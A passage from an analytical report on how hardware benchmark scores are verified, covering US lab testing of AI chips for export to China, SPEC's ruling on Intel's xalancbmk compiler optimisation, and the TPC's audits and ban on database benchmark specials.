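Exporters who want the easier review must have the chips tested in the United States before they leave. The application must state the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, connection speed to other chips, memory capacity and peak power consumption. They must also explain any change in these specifications since the chip went on sale, which should make it harder to alter a chip quietly for one market.

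A laboratory must then confirm the technical claims for every shipment. It must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and not be controlled by a company from China, Macau or any other country on the same US arms-embargo list. It may not own a stake in the exporter, the customer or any other party to the sale, or gain from the export beyond its testing fee. Buyers of chips for ordinary commercial use rarely get a check this independent of the maker.

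The fee could still cause bias. The exporter picks the laboratory, so a laboratory that finds problems may lose business to a more lenient competitor. The bureau can counter this in two ways. It says it will routinely confirm the accuracy of what exporters certify, and it can withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason. Exporters who use that laboratory then lose access to the easier review until they tell the bureau that they have chosen another. Withdrawal is a strong sanction, but no accreditation process identifies weak laboratories before they start work.

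The laboratory can test a representative sample from each batch instead of every chip. It chooses the sample itself, so the exporter cannot pick out unusually slow chips. The bureau did not set a sample size.

The certificate must confirm that the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, connection speed and memory capacity are at or below the figures in the application. A shortfall does not harm the exporter, which makes sense for a rule meant to keep fast chips out. The laboratory has to establish that a chip cannot exceed its rating. This is harder than proving that a machine can reach its rating, as Bell wanted, because a slow result may be caused by the program rather than the chip.

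The bureau did not prescribe a test method. If a laboratory's program reached 97% of a chip's true peak, as Arm's test code did in 2013, a chip with a true TPP of 21,500 would score about 20,860 and pass as an MI325X. To catch this, the laboratory would have to calculate the peak from the number of active units and the highest clock rate the chip can sustain, and use the timed run only as a check. It would also need to confirm that the buyer could not raise the clock or switch on spare units after delivery. These precautions matter much less for the H200 because of its wide margin.

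*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the rule, says that testing will verify a product's "performance and security", but the four figures that the rule requires laboratories to confirm all concern performance.

Testing may also serve a purpose unrelated to measurement. The chips come from Taiwan, and Tang and Tran explain that officials routed them through an American laboratory so that the United States could charge a 25% tariff on them. A very light inspection could satisfy that aim, so the existence of a testing step is weak evidence that the tests are thorough.

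### Licences and shipments since January

The rule took effect on 15 January 2026, but sales were slow to follow. On 24 February a Commerce Department official told Congress that NVIDIA had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By 11 May the bureau had approved 879,868 H200 and MI325X chips across 21 applications from NVIDIA and AMD, which had asked for more than 3.4 million. These figures come from a House committee report described in Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). But in July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

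The approvals show how little a limit on each chip restrains a large buyer. Tencent and its subsidiaries received approval for 150,000 chips. If all were H200s, the slower of the two models, they could together perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about a day and a half at 50% utilisation. The 2026 rule also caps quantity. For each model, the total TPP exported to China and Macau may not exceed half the total TPP its maker has shipped to American users. Because every chip of one model has the same TPP, this amounts to counting chips, and an error in the TPP figure would not affect the cap.

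China has been as much of an obstacle to H200 sales as the United States. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent were receiving the first deliveries that Beijing had allowed. Most of their allowance had to stay outside the mainland. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by November H200s were piling up in Hong Kong while Beijing held back approvals. On 17 November NVIDIA announced that it had stopped selling licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. Three days later it described its shipments as limited, legal and subject to strict conditions.

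The bureau's review of applications has also been criticized. People quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* said Kessler pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals and sometimes told them to go ahead over other departments' objections. Their account concerns licensing decisions, not the laboratory tests, but the same bureau supervises both.

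No laboratory appears to have been publicly named as a tester under the rule, and no test results appear to have been published. Exporters must give the bureau the laboratory's name and its certificate, but nobody has to publish them. If NVIDIA followed the rule, at least one laboratory has certified H200s since January. Outsiders cannot tell which one, how it measured TPP, or whether any chip has failed.

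## Processor benchmarks and compilers tuned to them

Benchmark scores depend on software as well as the chip. For processors, the most important software is often the compiler, which translates source code into instructions the chip can carry out. Chip makers also write compilers, and a compiler can speed up a benchmark without speeding up the programs customers use.

### How a processor score works

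The best-known processor scores come from SPEC, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, a non-profit organisation founded in 1988 whose members include hardware and software companies, universities and researchers. SPEC released its first suite of processor tests in 1989 and has replaced it six times. *The SPEC Benchmarks* explains that this is partly because a task that suits one generation of machines is too small for the next. SPEC (2026) released the latest version, SPEC CPU 2026, on 5 May.

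SPEC distributes its tests as source code, most of it taken from real applications such as file compressors, chess programs and weather models. The tester, usually a server manufacturer, supplies the machine and the compiler. The score for each test is a reference machine's time divided by the tested machine's time. In the throughput suites, which SPEC calls SPECrate, the tester runs many copies at once and multiplies the ratio by the number of copies. In SPEC's example, the reference machine ran one copy of an Othello-playing program in 638 seconds, and another machine ran four copies in 294.95 seconds. That machine scores 4 × 638 / 294.95 = 8.65.

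The tester runs every test three times and keeps the median, or twice and keeps the slower result. The overall score is the geometric mean of the individual scores, which for ten tests is the tenth root of their product. Making one of the ten tests run twice as fast raises the overall score by a factor of 2^(1/10), or about 7%, and making it run ten times as fast raises the score by 26%. The gain is the same whichever test is sped up, so a company looking for a higher score does best to work on the program that is easiest to speed up.

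SPEC intends its scores to reflect the processor, memory and compiler together. *Achieving Consistent and Comparable CPU Evaluation Outcomes* (2024) criticises this approach because testers choose their own settings. Two scores may therefore come from set-ups that are not equivalent, and scores from one set-up may not show how the processors would compare under another. The paper's experiments largely followed SPEC's 2017 method and varied only the compiler settings and the number of benchmark copies.

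### Legitimate optimisations and benchmark specials

A benchmark special is a feature or optimisation that raises a benchmark score without helping real users. SPEC defines it in the rules for its 2026 suites as a method "artificially or narrowly tuned to a SPEC benchmark" that does not reasonably apply to independently written programs in real use. A legitimate optimisation may raise the score just as much, but it also speeds up other programs. The organisations that run the main database benchmarks and MLPerf, a set of AI benchmarks, also ban benchmark specials.

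The definition is harder to apply than it looks, because most of the famous cases involved a legitimate technique. Dhrystone, a small artificial program that Reinhold Weicker published in 1984, did arithmetic and copied text but made little use of the results. A compiler may leave out any work that doesn't affect a program's output, which is called dead-code elimination. This is legitimate because it helps every program that contains leftover code, but on Dhrystone it raised the score by skipping work the benchmark was supposed to time. SPEC gives the extreme example of a test that runs a loop a billion times, where a compiler that skips the loop appears to be a billion times faster. The remedy is to make the program print its results, as a later version of Dhrystone did.

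SPEC's first suite had a similar weakness. One of its ten programs, matrix300, multiplied 300-by-300 matrices and spent nearly all its time in one short loop. Compiler writers had their compilers rearrange the loop to work on blocks small enough to fit in the processor's fast on-chip memory, which made the program run several times faster. Linpack comes close to peak speed in the same way, and blocking helps much real scientific code, so this optimization would probably not count as a special under the 2026 definition. The fault lay in the test, because a fivefold gain on one loop was enough to raise the whole suite's score by 17%. SPEC left matrix300 out of its next suite, in 1992.

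The case of 179.art, a program in the CPU2000 suite that used a small neural network to find objects in a thermal image, is less clear. Sun Microsystems, which made both processors and compilers, changed its compiler to reorder the program's loops so that they read memory in a better sequence, and the score on art rose several-fold. Reordering loops is a textbook technique, but a compiler first checks whether certain conditions hold, and these can be so specific that only one program meets them. An outsider can't tell whether the conditions are that specific from the faster time, or even from the name of the technique.

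In the 2006 suite, the easy target was libquantum, which simulates a quantum computer. It mostly goes through one long list, making the same small change to each entry. Compilers began to pack the parts of each entry that the loop needed close together, and to divide the loop among all the processor's cores. Scores on libquantum rose far above those on the other tests, and a suite meant to show the speed of a single task was partly measuring the number of cores. Both techniques are general, so it would be hard to call them specials. SPEC again responded by changing the tests. It dropped libquantum from the 2017 suites, and it forbids compilers to spread a program over several cores in the throughput suites, although it still permits this in the speed suites.

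Graphics chips have had the same problem. According to Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*, critics accused NVIDIA in 2003 of tuning its driver, the software that controls the chip, to raise its score on the benchmark 3DMark 2003.

### SPEC's ruling on Intel's compiler

In early 2024 SPEC ruled against Intel's compiler for a reason that doesn't apply to the older cases. It found that the compiler had performed a transformation that specifically sped up one program in the 2017 suites, xalancbmk, "using a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset", and that the transformation had "narrow applicability". The program is based on Xalan, open-source software that converts XML, a format for structured documents, into web pages and other text. It appears as 523.xalancbmk_r in the throughput suite and 623.xalancbmk_s in the speed suite.

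SPEC attached a note with this finding to every affected result and stopped publishing new ones that used the optimisation. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) reported the notes that February, and Tom's Hardware put the total at more than 2,600. Most of the results came from servers with Intel's fourth-generation Xeon processors (Sapphire Rapids). The compiler versions involved were 2022.0 to 2023.0.

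SPEC's note does not describe the transformation, but its wording narrows the possibilities. An ordinary compiler works from the source code and usually has to produce instructions that are fast for whatever data the user supplies later. A developer who knows the data in advance can tune the compiler to it. If a certain list in the test is always long, for example, the compiler can produce code that is slow for short lists and very fast for long ones. The answers stay correct, but the speed depends on a fact about the benchmark that may not be true of customers' programs.

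SPEC's ruling doesn't establish that anyone at Intel meant to deceive. A reader commenting on ServeTheHome's article suggested that the tuning could have happened innocently, because developers run each new compiler version on the same test programs and the compiler gradually becomes tuned to them. Another thought similar code might well appear in other document converters. Either could be true, but SPEC's rules don't require intent. It ruled on what the compiler did, which is easier to establish.

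TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* includes Intel's reply. The company said "We respect the SPEC committee decision" and that it was focused on performance in real work. Intel did not dispute the finding or explain the optimisation.

It is unclear how SPEC discovered the optimisation. TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* credits an internal SPEC audit but gives no details. ServeTheHome noticed that Intel had already removed the optimisation by version 2023.2.3 of its compiler, before the notes appeared, and guessed that the parties had discussed it privately earlier. The order of events fits that guess but doesn't prove it.

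### How much the scores changed

The best-known comparison, ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example*, sets an HPE server with two 60-core Xeon Platinum 8490H processors, whose result has the note, beside a Dell server with two 60-core Platinum 8580s and the newer compiler. The two chips' cores are almost identical in design, but the 8580's base clock is 100 megahertz higher and its maximum clock 500 megahertz higher, so it should be faster on every test. It was faster on nine of the ten but clearly slower on xalancbmk. ServeTheHome concluded that the optimisation had raised overall scores by a single-digit percentage.

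The servers are only roughly matched, since the maker, the processor generation and the compiler all differ. SPEC's own database has a closer match. In March 2023 the server maker xFusion tested its 2288H V6 with two Xeon Gold 6326 processors, and SPEC lists the result, with the note, at 282, or 141 per processor. SPEC (2024) lists the same server model with one Xeon Gold 6326, a newer compiler and no sign of the special optimization, at 135. The score with the note is about 4.4% higher per processor.

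That agrees with an estimate from the technology site Phoronix, quoted by TechRadar, of around 4% on the throughput suite and 9% on the speed suite. The overall score is a geometric mean of ten tests, so a small overall gain from one test implies a large gain on that test. If one test alone raised the overall score by a factor of g, that test's score rose by a factor of g¹⁰.

| Comparison | Gain in overall score | Gain on xalancbmk alone that would produce it |
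|---|---|---|
| xFusion server, throughput | 4.4% | about 54% |
| Phoronix estimate, throughput | 4% | about 48% |
| Phoronix estimate, speed | 9% | about 137% |

The right-hand column is accurate only if the other nine scores stayed the same, and a newer compiler usually changes several. Another pair of records gives a smaller figure. A marked result in SPEC (2023), from a server running 144 copies, has a xalancbmk score of 707. An xFusion server in SPEC (2024), tested after the ruling with 152 copies, scored 617, or 13% lower, although it was 4% to 12% faster on four other tests. Adjusted for that general advantage, the gain from the special optimization was about 24% on xalancbmk. These two servers are less alike than the pair with the Gold 6326, so the higher figure is probably more accurate for the Gold 6326.

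A 4% or 9% advantage would matter to a company choosing between two similar servers, though it would not affect a training-compute estimate.

### Why the results stayed

SPEC published the xFusion result on 11 April 2023, and the page with the note dates from 29 January 2024, more than nine months later. Another marked result, in SPEC (2022), is from September 2022, about sixteen months before the notes. Until SPEC added the notes, buyers could read these scores with no warning.

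SPEC left the results in its database "for historical reference", although many news reports said it had invalidated them. The page for the xFusion server still lists a score of 282. The note appears below the score, among the technical details, and anyone using a score copied in 2023 will not see it.

SPEC could have taken stronger measures, since its rules allow it to require a new run or make the tester correct the problem. Retesting more than 2,600 systems would have been expensive, and server makers would have paid most of the bill, even though Intel wrote the compiler. There is also a case for keeping the records, because they contain the score for each test. Anyone can leave out xalancbmk and recompute the mean. For the xFusion server, the other nine tests give 267. That number can be compared with a nine-test mean for another machine, but not with an ordinary ten-test score, because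 xalancbmk is a high-scoring test even without the special optimization. If SPEC had deleted the records, nobody could have done this or measured how large the gain had been.

### What SPEC's rules caught and missed

SPEC has two kinds of processor score, base and peak. For a base score, the tester must use the same compiler and settings (flags) for all programs in a suite that are written in the same language. For the optional peak score, the tester can choose settings for each program separately. This peak score is unrelated to the peak performance on a datasheet. The base score shows roughly the performance available to a user who wants speed but won't tune each program by hand.

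Testers must also disclose the machine, the compiler version and every flag, and explain what each flag does. They may not use the names of a benchmark's files or routines in a flag. SPEC's tools check that the programs give the right answers. Under rule 1.4 of the 2017 suites, the rule SPEC cited against Intel's compiler, anyone who publishes a result is in effect claiming that the methods behind it improve performance "for a class of programs larger than the SPEC CPU 2017 suites".

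| Rule | What it can catch | What happened in the Intel case |
|---|---|---|
| Same compiler and flags for base scores | A tester who tunes each program separately | Missed it, because the tuning was inside the compiler |
| Disclosure of compiler and flags | Undeclared or unusual settings | Did not expose the special, but recorded the compiler version behind each result |
| Results that others can reproduce | Invented or accidental scores | Missed it, because the same compiler gives the same score again |
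| Checking of answers | Skipped or faulty work | Did not stop it |
| General applicability (rule 1.4) | Tuning that helps only the benchmark | Gave SPEC its grounds, more than a year after the earliest marked results |
| Review by SPEC members | Breaches that a competitor can see | Let the results through when the testers submitted them |

The xFusion record shows why disclosure wasn't enough to reveal the special optimisation. It lists all the flags for the C++ programs, including xalancbmk. They set the general optimisation level, unroll loops, allow faster but less exact arithmetic and rearrange data in memory. None refers to xalancbmk, and the same flags applied to three other C++ programs in the suite, so a competitor reviewing the page would have seen a normal Intel configuration. The disclosed information did later make it possible to find the results that depended on the optimisation.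 ServeTheHome checked about a hundred records and found that the notes followed the compiler version.

Rule 1.4 put the burden on the wrong party by requiring the tester to be able to make a credible public claim that some class of real applications would benefit from a method. The tester was xFusion, but the method was inside a compiler written by Intel. According to the record, the programs had been built on a different computer, with older Xeon processors. SPEC's rules allow this and mention that testers sometimes receive ready-built programs from someone else. A server maker in that position may not have run the compiler, and could hardly know what it had done to one program out of ten.

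SPEC relies on testers to be honest about compilers tuned to its benchmarks. In its 2017 rules, it assumes that the tester is honest and states that it "does not employ an independent auditor process". Testers can publish a result without SPEC's review, though they must still follow the rules or label the number as an estimate. Results that are submitted to SPEC are reviewed by other members, many of them competitors with a strong motive to find a fault. This works well for catching odd configurations. SPEC's rules give the example of a company that advertises a score without mentioning that it took 50 chips, which a rival with 25 can then point out. Under the 2026 rules, any member can demand the raw file behind a public claim, and the other members must get it within ten working days, but raw data doesn't show what a compiler looks for inside a program.

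### The rules for the 2026 suites

SPEC conceded in its 2017 rules that it was sometimes hard to draw an exact line between an optimisation that happens to help a benchmark and one aimed only at it. SPEC tries to draw that line in its 2026 rules, which turn the old implied claim into a ban on benchmark specials and set out four tests, labelled A to D.

Under test A, a method is a special if anyone can show that something specific to SPEC, such as a file name, triggers it, or that the compiler contains parts of a SPEC program or its data. A method is also a special if it depends on information that could only have come from a SPEC benchmark before compilation, which closely resembles the finding against Intel. That condition does not cover trying many flags and keeping the fastest, which SPEC still permits.

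Under Test B, a method is not a special if it speeds up at least one independently written, real-world piece of code by more than 1.75%. The tester compares the median of ten runs with the method on against the median of ten with it off. If a method meets both A and B, or neither, SPEC's committee has to weigh softer evidence under C and D. A method is more likely to be judged a special if its conditions are so specific that they wouldn't reasonably arise in a real program. It is less likely to be judged one if it helps very different programs, or if the developers of a "community" compiler have accepted it into their own code.

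A threshold of 1.75% is low compared with a gain of around 50% on xalancbmk. The real-world code can also be just a portion of a program, so a vendor defending a benchmark-specific optimization could search a lot of software for one passage that benefits slightly. SPEC has limited this. The evidence that the committee weighs under C and D cannot come from a program designed or altered to resemble a SPEC test, and SPEC must be able to see the program's source code, build instructions and inputs. A vendor that passes B but fails A also goes to the committee instead of being cleared.

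The 2026 rules will make it much easier to settle an accusation, but they don't make accusations more likely and change little about the harder problem of detection. SPEC still has no independent auditor and assumes that testers are honest. Test B requires switching the method off, and if there is no public flag for that, perhaps only the company that wrote the compiler can do it.

Two other changes may do more to limit this tuning. SPEC now encourages testers to use community compilers, according to its slides on the new suites (SPEC, 2026). Anyone can read the code of an open-source compiler such as GCC, so competitors could find an optimization written for a single test. The suites are also larger. The integer throughput suite has fourteen tests instead of ten, so a 54% gain on one of them would raise the overall score by 3.2% rather than 4.4%. The integer speed suite now has thirteen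 tests, which would shrink the 9% gain reported by Phoronix to about 7%.

The 2026 suites no longer include Xalancbmk. SPEC planned to stop accepting results for the 2017 version in early November 2026, six months after announcing the new one. Replacing the tests makes vendors' existing tuning useless, at least for a while. It also interrupts the historical record, because no formula converts a 2017 score into a 2026 score.

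Intel still uses performance to sell its compilers. It promotes its 2026 compiler with internal tests against GCC on SPEC CPU 2026, and describes the choice of compiler as one of the decisions that affect performance most.

### Intel's compiler on rival processors

A compiler can also distort a comparison without being tuned to a particular benchmark. In December 2009 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Intel over its treatment of competitors. Part of the complaint concerned programs built with Intel's compiler. These programs could include several versions of the same routine, with the faster ones using newer processor instructions. When a program ran, it checked which company had made the processor. On a chip from AMD, Intel's main rival, it could then choose a slow version even if the chip supported the instructions the fast version needed.

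This is close to the reverse of a benchmark special. The compiler could improve Intel's relative result on a test by leaving AMD's processors running worse code, without making Intel's any faster. Customers who bought programs built this way also got slower software on AMD machines. A benchmark publisher that used Intel's compiler in good faith would report a gap between the two companies' chips that was partly due to the compiler. The FTC alleged that Intel had not told software makers or the public about this.

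SPEC distributes its benchmarks as source code, which gives some protection because AMD and the server makers that use its chips can choose a different compiler from Intel's. ServeTheHome saw no AMD systems among the results marked in 2024, and attributed this to those companies having little reason to use Intel's compiler. A benchmark distributed already compiled doesn't allow that choice, and SPEC lists distributing benchmarks this way as a common mistake in benchmark design.

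Intel settled with the FTC in August 2010 without admitting that it had broken the law. The settlement's terms on compilers mostly required disclosure. Intel agreed to tell software developers that its compilers might not optimise as well for other companies' processors as for its own, and to reimburse those who wanted to rebuild their programs with a different compiler.

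## Database benchmarks and independent auditors

SPEC relies on testers' honesty and on competitors' review of published results. Since 1993, the main publisher of database benchmarks, the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), has required an independent audit before results are published. The TPC is also an industry body whose members compete, and it adopted most of its rules in response to particular abuses.

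A database system stores records, such as bank balances, and lets many people read and change them at once. A transaction is one complete piece of business, such as a withdrawal. Benchmarks usually score a system by the number of transactions per second (tps) it can process.

### TP1 and DebitCredit

In the early 1970s a large bank wanted to put 1,000 branches, 10,000 tellers and 10 million accounts on one computer system. According to *Not just correct, but correct and fast*, DeWitt and Levine's account of the computer scientist Jim Gray's work on benchmarks, the bank asked suppliers for 100 transactions per second, with 95% finished in under a second. An internal IBM test called TP1 imitated this workload. For each transaction, the computer read a message from a teller, updated the customer's account, added a line to a history file, updated the teller's and the branch's records, and replied.

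TP1 spread outside IBM, and by the mid-1980s vendors were advertising their scores on it. Shanley (1998), in *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years*, the council's own history, identifies two flaws. The test was badly defined and unsupervised, and it fed transactions to the machine in a batch, with no network or tellers. A real system would have had to exchange messages with 100 tellers for every transaction per second the bank required, so leaving them out reduced the machine's work and raised its score.

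Gray, then at the computer maker Tandem, published a stricter test called DebitCredit in the magazine *Datamation* on 1 April 1985, signing it "Anon et al." to protect co-authors who had supplied results from their own companies. *A Measure of Transaction Processing Power* (Anon, 1985) put the network and the tellers back and required vendors to publish the price of the whole system along with its speed. It also required the database to hold 100,000 accounts for each tps claimed. Without this rule, a vendor could shrink the database until it fitted in memory, which was 2 to 4 megabytes on computers of the time, and avoid most of the slow reads from disk.

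The article's five anonymous systems ranged from 1 transaction per second (tps), at $400,000 per tps, to 400 tps, at $40,000 per tps. Vendors soon advertised their own DebitCredit scores, but according to Shanley they often deleted key requirements to improve their results. They could also withhold their methods. In about 1989 the trade publication Tech Monitor wrote that IBM was still waiting for a report the computer maker DEC had promised the year before, explaining how it had arrived at its measurements.

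In 1987 Tandem reached 208 transactions per second on the DebitCredit benchmark and published a full account of the run. The TPC credits that account as the origin of both its disclosure report and its audit. Tandem's *NonStop SQL Benchmark Workbook* (1987) lists the programs that processed the transactions and simulated the tellers. It also includes a letter from outside auditors at the Codd and Date Consulting Group, though the letter refers to "the portions" of the benchmark that they audited.

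### Disclosure, challenges and fair use

In August 1988 Omri Serlin, an industry analyst, persuaded eight companies to found the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC). Its first benchmark, TPC-A, came out in November 1989 and was a stricter version of the earlier DebitCredit benchmark. Vendors had to simulate ten terminals for each transaction per second, include the terminals in the price, and show that the database kept its records correct through errors and crashes. According to DeWitt and Levine, the crash tests exposed many faults, even in mature products, so this rule benefited customers regardless of its effect on the scores.

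The council also required a full disclosure report for every result, containing everything another party would need to repeat the run. This was its response to secret and shortened tests, and it made omissions visible. A second benchmark, TPC-B, left out the network and the tellers, the same omission that had discredited TP1. Opponents within the council argued that it would produce artificially high speeds and low prices, but it passed in August 1990 because makers of servers and database software thought it better represented what they sold. This time buyers could see the omission in the rules, and every vendor had to omit the same things.

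Disclosure led rivals to complain as soon as results appeared, and the council had no way to settle the complaints. During 1990 and 1991 it began to let companies and members of the public challenge results through its Technical Advisory Board. The board investigates and makes a recommendation, and the full council votes. If the council finds a significant breach, it removes the result from the official list.

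The evidence that the TPC's challenge procedure worked comes from Hal Berenson, an engineer at DEC. In an online post, *Re: Oracle threatens to sue Standish over an article*, Berenson (1993) wrote that challenges happened all the time and that vendors had withdrawn several results after technical rulings or after finding their own mistakes. DEC itself had withdrawn a result for its database, Rdb, when the TPC clarified a technicality after publication. The tested machine was already obsolete, and rerunning and re-auditing the test would have cost tens of thousands of dollars. Berenson could not recall any public censure or expulsion. The procedure did remove results, but only after vendors had been able to use them in advertisements.

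By 1991 companies were building marketing campaigns around their results, and they often claimed much more than the tests supported. Critics called this "benchmarketing". That June the council adopted a fair-use policy requiring accuracy, completeness and care in any publicity that cited a TPC result. For serious violations, it could fine a company or order it to retract a claim.

### Oracle's discrete transactions

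In June 1992 Oracle announced version 7 of its database software, along with TPC results far above those of version 6. On one model of DEC computer, the TPC-B score rose from 153 to 315. Levine (1992), in *Oracle TPC Benchmarks and "discrete transactions"*, traced part of the rise to a new feature. Levine worked for Tandem, a rival of Oracle, but took most of the technical detail from Oracle's own manual.

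Oracle's software normally saved the old version of a record before changing it, so that it could reverse the change if something went wrong and a long-running query could keep reading the data as they were when the query began. A discrete transaction held its changes in memory until it finished, then applied them directly, so it did not have to save the old version. That made it faster, but any long query that needed the old version failed with the error "snapshot too old". A discrete transaction also couldn't read its own changes or alter the same block of data twice.

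The TPC-A transaction fitted these limits closely because it was short and touched each record once. But the test required the account's new balance, which a discrete transaction couldn't read back. The testers got it by adding a trigger, a small program that runs automatically when a record changes.

Not all of the gain came from this feature. The testers had also changed how the database looked up accounts, and Oracle had made other improvements. The effect of discrete transactions alone is unknown.

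In April 1993 the Standish Group, a Massachusetts consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding discrete transactions solely to inflate its TPC-A results. According to Tech Monitor, the firm said that these transactions kept just enough integrity features to pass the test, and that few if any customers could use them in real applications. It called the results "seriously misleading" and a violation of the TPC's spirit. Auditors had already checked the disputed results, which IBM, Hewlett-Packard and DEC had published on their own machines. But auditors check a run against the rules, and at the time no rule mentioned benchmark specials.

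Oracle argued in its defence that it had followed the rules, and that nobody could fairly accuse it of violating a spirit that the specifications did not mention. It also said the feature was meant for customers who process large numbers of short transactions. Oracle sued Standish for defamation and trade libel. Tech Monitor reported a rumour that Tandem was financing Standish, and Tandem, like Standish, was calling for a review of the council's policies. The rumour is a reason to be careful about Standish's motives, but the feature's restrictions appear in Oracle's manual regardless of who paid for the report.

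Berenson's account is the most useful of the three because part of it goes against DEC's interest. DEC sold Rdb in competition with Oracle, yet Berenson wrote that Oracle's results were completely valid. Several parties had searched for a violation, and the council had rejected the only challenge. Berenson also doubted that a ban on benchmark specials could work, since what counted as one was "in the eye of the beholder". Rdb had its own tuning features that helped only systems with very heavy updating. A rule requiring vendors to produce a customer who used a feature would also have to set how many customers were enough.

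Years later, Berenson wrote more bluntly in a blog post, *Discrete Transactions and benchmark cheating*, that DEC's engineers had been unable to think of any real application for the feature and that DEC had pushed hard for a rule against such features. Berenson admitted that DEC had also pushed the limits at every opportunity. DEC added features inspired by the benchmarks only if some class of real applications could use them, but nobody outside the company could check this.

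The council never formally decided whether discrete transactions were a benchmark special. The rejected challenge didn't settle the question because the rules didn't cover it. Oracle was right about the rules, but Standish was probably right that few customers would see the gain.

### Clause 0.2

The council adopted a ban in September 1993. Clause 0.2, as it appears in the TPC (2010) specification for the later benchmark TPC-C, forbids anything whose primary purpose is to improve TPC results "without any corresponding applicability to real-world applications and environments". It covers prices as well as technology. It meets Berenson's objection by asking for a judgement on the balance of the evidence instead of a proof, and it gives eight questions to guide the judge. Discrete transactions make a good test of them:

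| Question in Clause 0.2 (shortened) | Discrete transactions |
|---|---|
| Is it available, documented and supported? | Yes, in Oracle's manual, though Standish called it poorly documented |
| Do restrictions limit its use beyond the benchmark? | Yes, many |
| Is it poorly integrated into the product? | Largely, since it broke Oracle's usual way of serving long queries |
| Does it exploit the limited nature of the test? | Yes |
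| Does the vendor discourage its use? | No; the manual recommended it for some large databases |
| Does it need uncommon skill? | Yes; users had to know how the database physically stored their records |
| Is the pricing unusual? | Not part of the dispute |
| Do customers use it, or will they? | DEC's engineers could find no real application |

The feature would probably have failed, and the close match suggests that the council wrote several of the questions with this case in mind. Unlike SPEC's 2026 rules, Clause 0.2 sets no minimum gain on independent code. A vendor can't pass it by finding one obscure program that benefits, but two honest judges could disagree about whether a feature passes.

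Clause 0.2 took effect for TPC-A and TPC-B in June 1994. Oracle chose not to test discrete transactions against it and withdrew all its results by October. This is the best evidence that the clause worked, since Oracle had strong reasons to keep its scores. But Oracle lost less than this suggests, because TPC-C had been available since 1992 and the council stopped accepting TPC-A results at the end of 1995.

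### Certified auditors

The dispute also convinced the council that it was acting too late, because by the time it could remove a bad result from the list, the vendor had advertised it and competitors had lost sales. Independent audits had been "highly recommended" since the start. In September and December 1993, the council voted to make them compulsory, to certify the auditors itself, and to require approval before a vendor submitted or publicised a result.

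*Database benchmarks* (Szárnyas, 2026), a talk by the operator of a similar organisation for graph databases, describes the current process. The company being tested, called the sponsor, commissions the auditor, runs the test and writes the full disclosure report. The auditor then checks the results and can rerun the test or add others, such as cutting the power to see whether the data survive.

Auditors can check directly for benchmark specials. The TPC-H benchmark consists of 22 known queries, so a database could recognise them and answer each with a plan its engineers had prepared by hand. The auditor can replace the table and column names with meaningless strings. A system that relied on recognising the names then has to work out the answer as it would for any customer. SPEC's rules forbid compilers to respond to a benchmark's file names, but SPEC sends nobody to rename the files. Renaming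 tables and columns does not stop a system from recognising a query by its shape.

Auditors depend on sponsors for their fees, and few people know the tests well enough to do the work. François Raab, who edited the TPC-C standard, also audited results under it, including the one in TPC's *Sun Starfire Enterprise 10000 using Oracle8i* (1999). An auditor who helped write the rules is harder to fool, but the audit then relies heavily on that person's own reading of them.

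Shanley, the council's own chief operations officer, called the auditing system very effective at stopping bad results before publication, but the history doesn't include a count of the runs that auditors rejected or corrected. By the mid-1990s, most observers agreed that flagrant violations had largely stopped, according to Computer Business Review, which interviewed vendors, analysts and independent laboratories. Curtis Franklin, who directed one of those laboratories, saw definite progress but thought nobody was convinced that vendors had stopped cheating. Audits, Clause 0.2 and a harder benchmark all arrived within months of each other, so the improvement can't be credited to the auditors alone.

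### What the TPC-A scores measured

The first TPC-A result, in 1990, was 33 transactions per second (tps), and the highest was 3,692. Shanley concluded that real systems had not improved by as much, because the increase was "just too great". The history gives four reasons for the increase. Vendors ran the first test mainly for bragging rights and did little tuning. Later, hardware and software got faster, vendors fixed faults that the benchmark had exposed, and they learned from one another how best to run the test.

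Two of those reasons, the untuned first run and the shared tricks, amount to learning the test. Shanley doesn't say how much of the rise each of the four reasons explains, but the published prices can be used to estimate a rough limit. Multiplying each score by its cost per tps gives the price of the whole system.

| | First result | Highest result | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions per second | 33 | 3,692 | 112 times higher |
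| Cost per tps | $25,500 | $4,873 | 5.2 times lower |
| Price of the whole system | about $0.84 million | about $18 million | 21 times higher |

Most of the headline increase came from testing a much more expensive system. Speed per dollar rose fivefold, and that gain includes cheaper hardware, better software and every trick the vendors learned. Learning the test therefore contributed less than a factor of five, unless large computers cost much more per tps than small ones, which would hide some of the gain.

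Vendors could also manipulate the price per tps. The benchmark required ten terminals per tps, so the record system's price had to include nearly 37,000 terminals. Some vendors made special, very cheap terminals to lower the total, and Shanley admitted to Computer Business Review that this had become a game. In February 1995 the council removed terminals from the price of a TPC-C system.

The competition also produced real improvements. Berenson credited TPC-A and TPC-B with a roughly tenfold gain in the efficiency of simple queries, disk access and recovery from failures since 1987, and thought nearly every customer had benefited. By 1993 those gains had run out, and he wanted both tests retired. When Gray published DebitCredit in 1985, engineers regarded 1,000 transactions per second as unreachable. In 2005 he ran the test at over 8,000 on a two-year-old laptop, although he relaxed his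 own rule on the size of the database.

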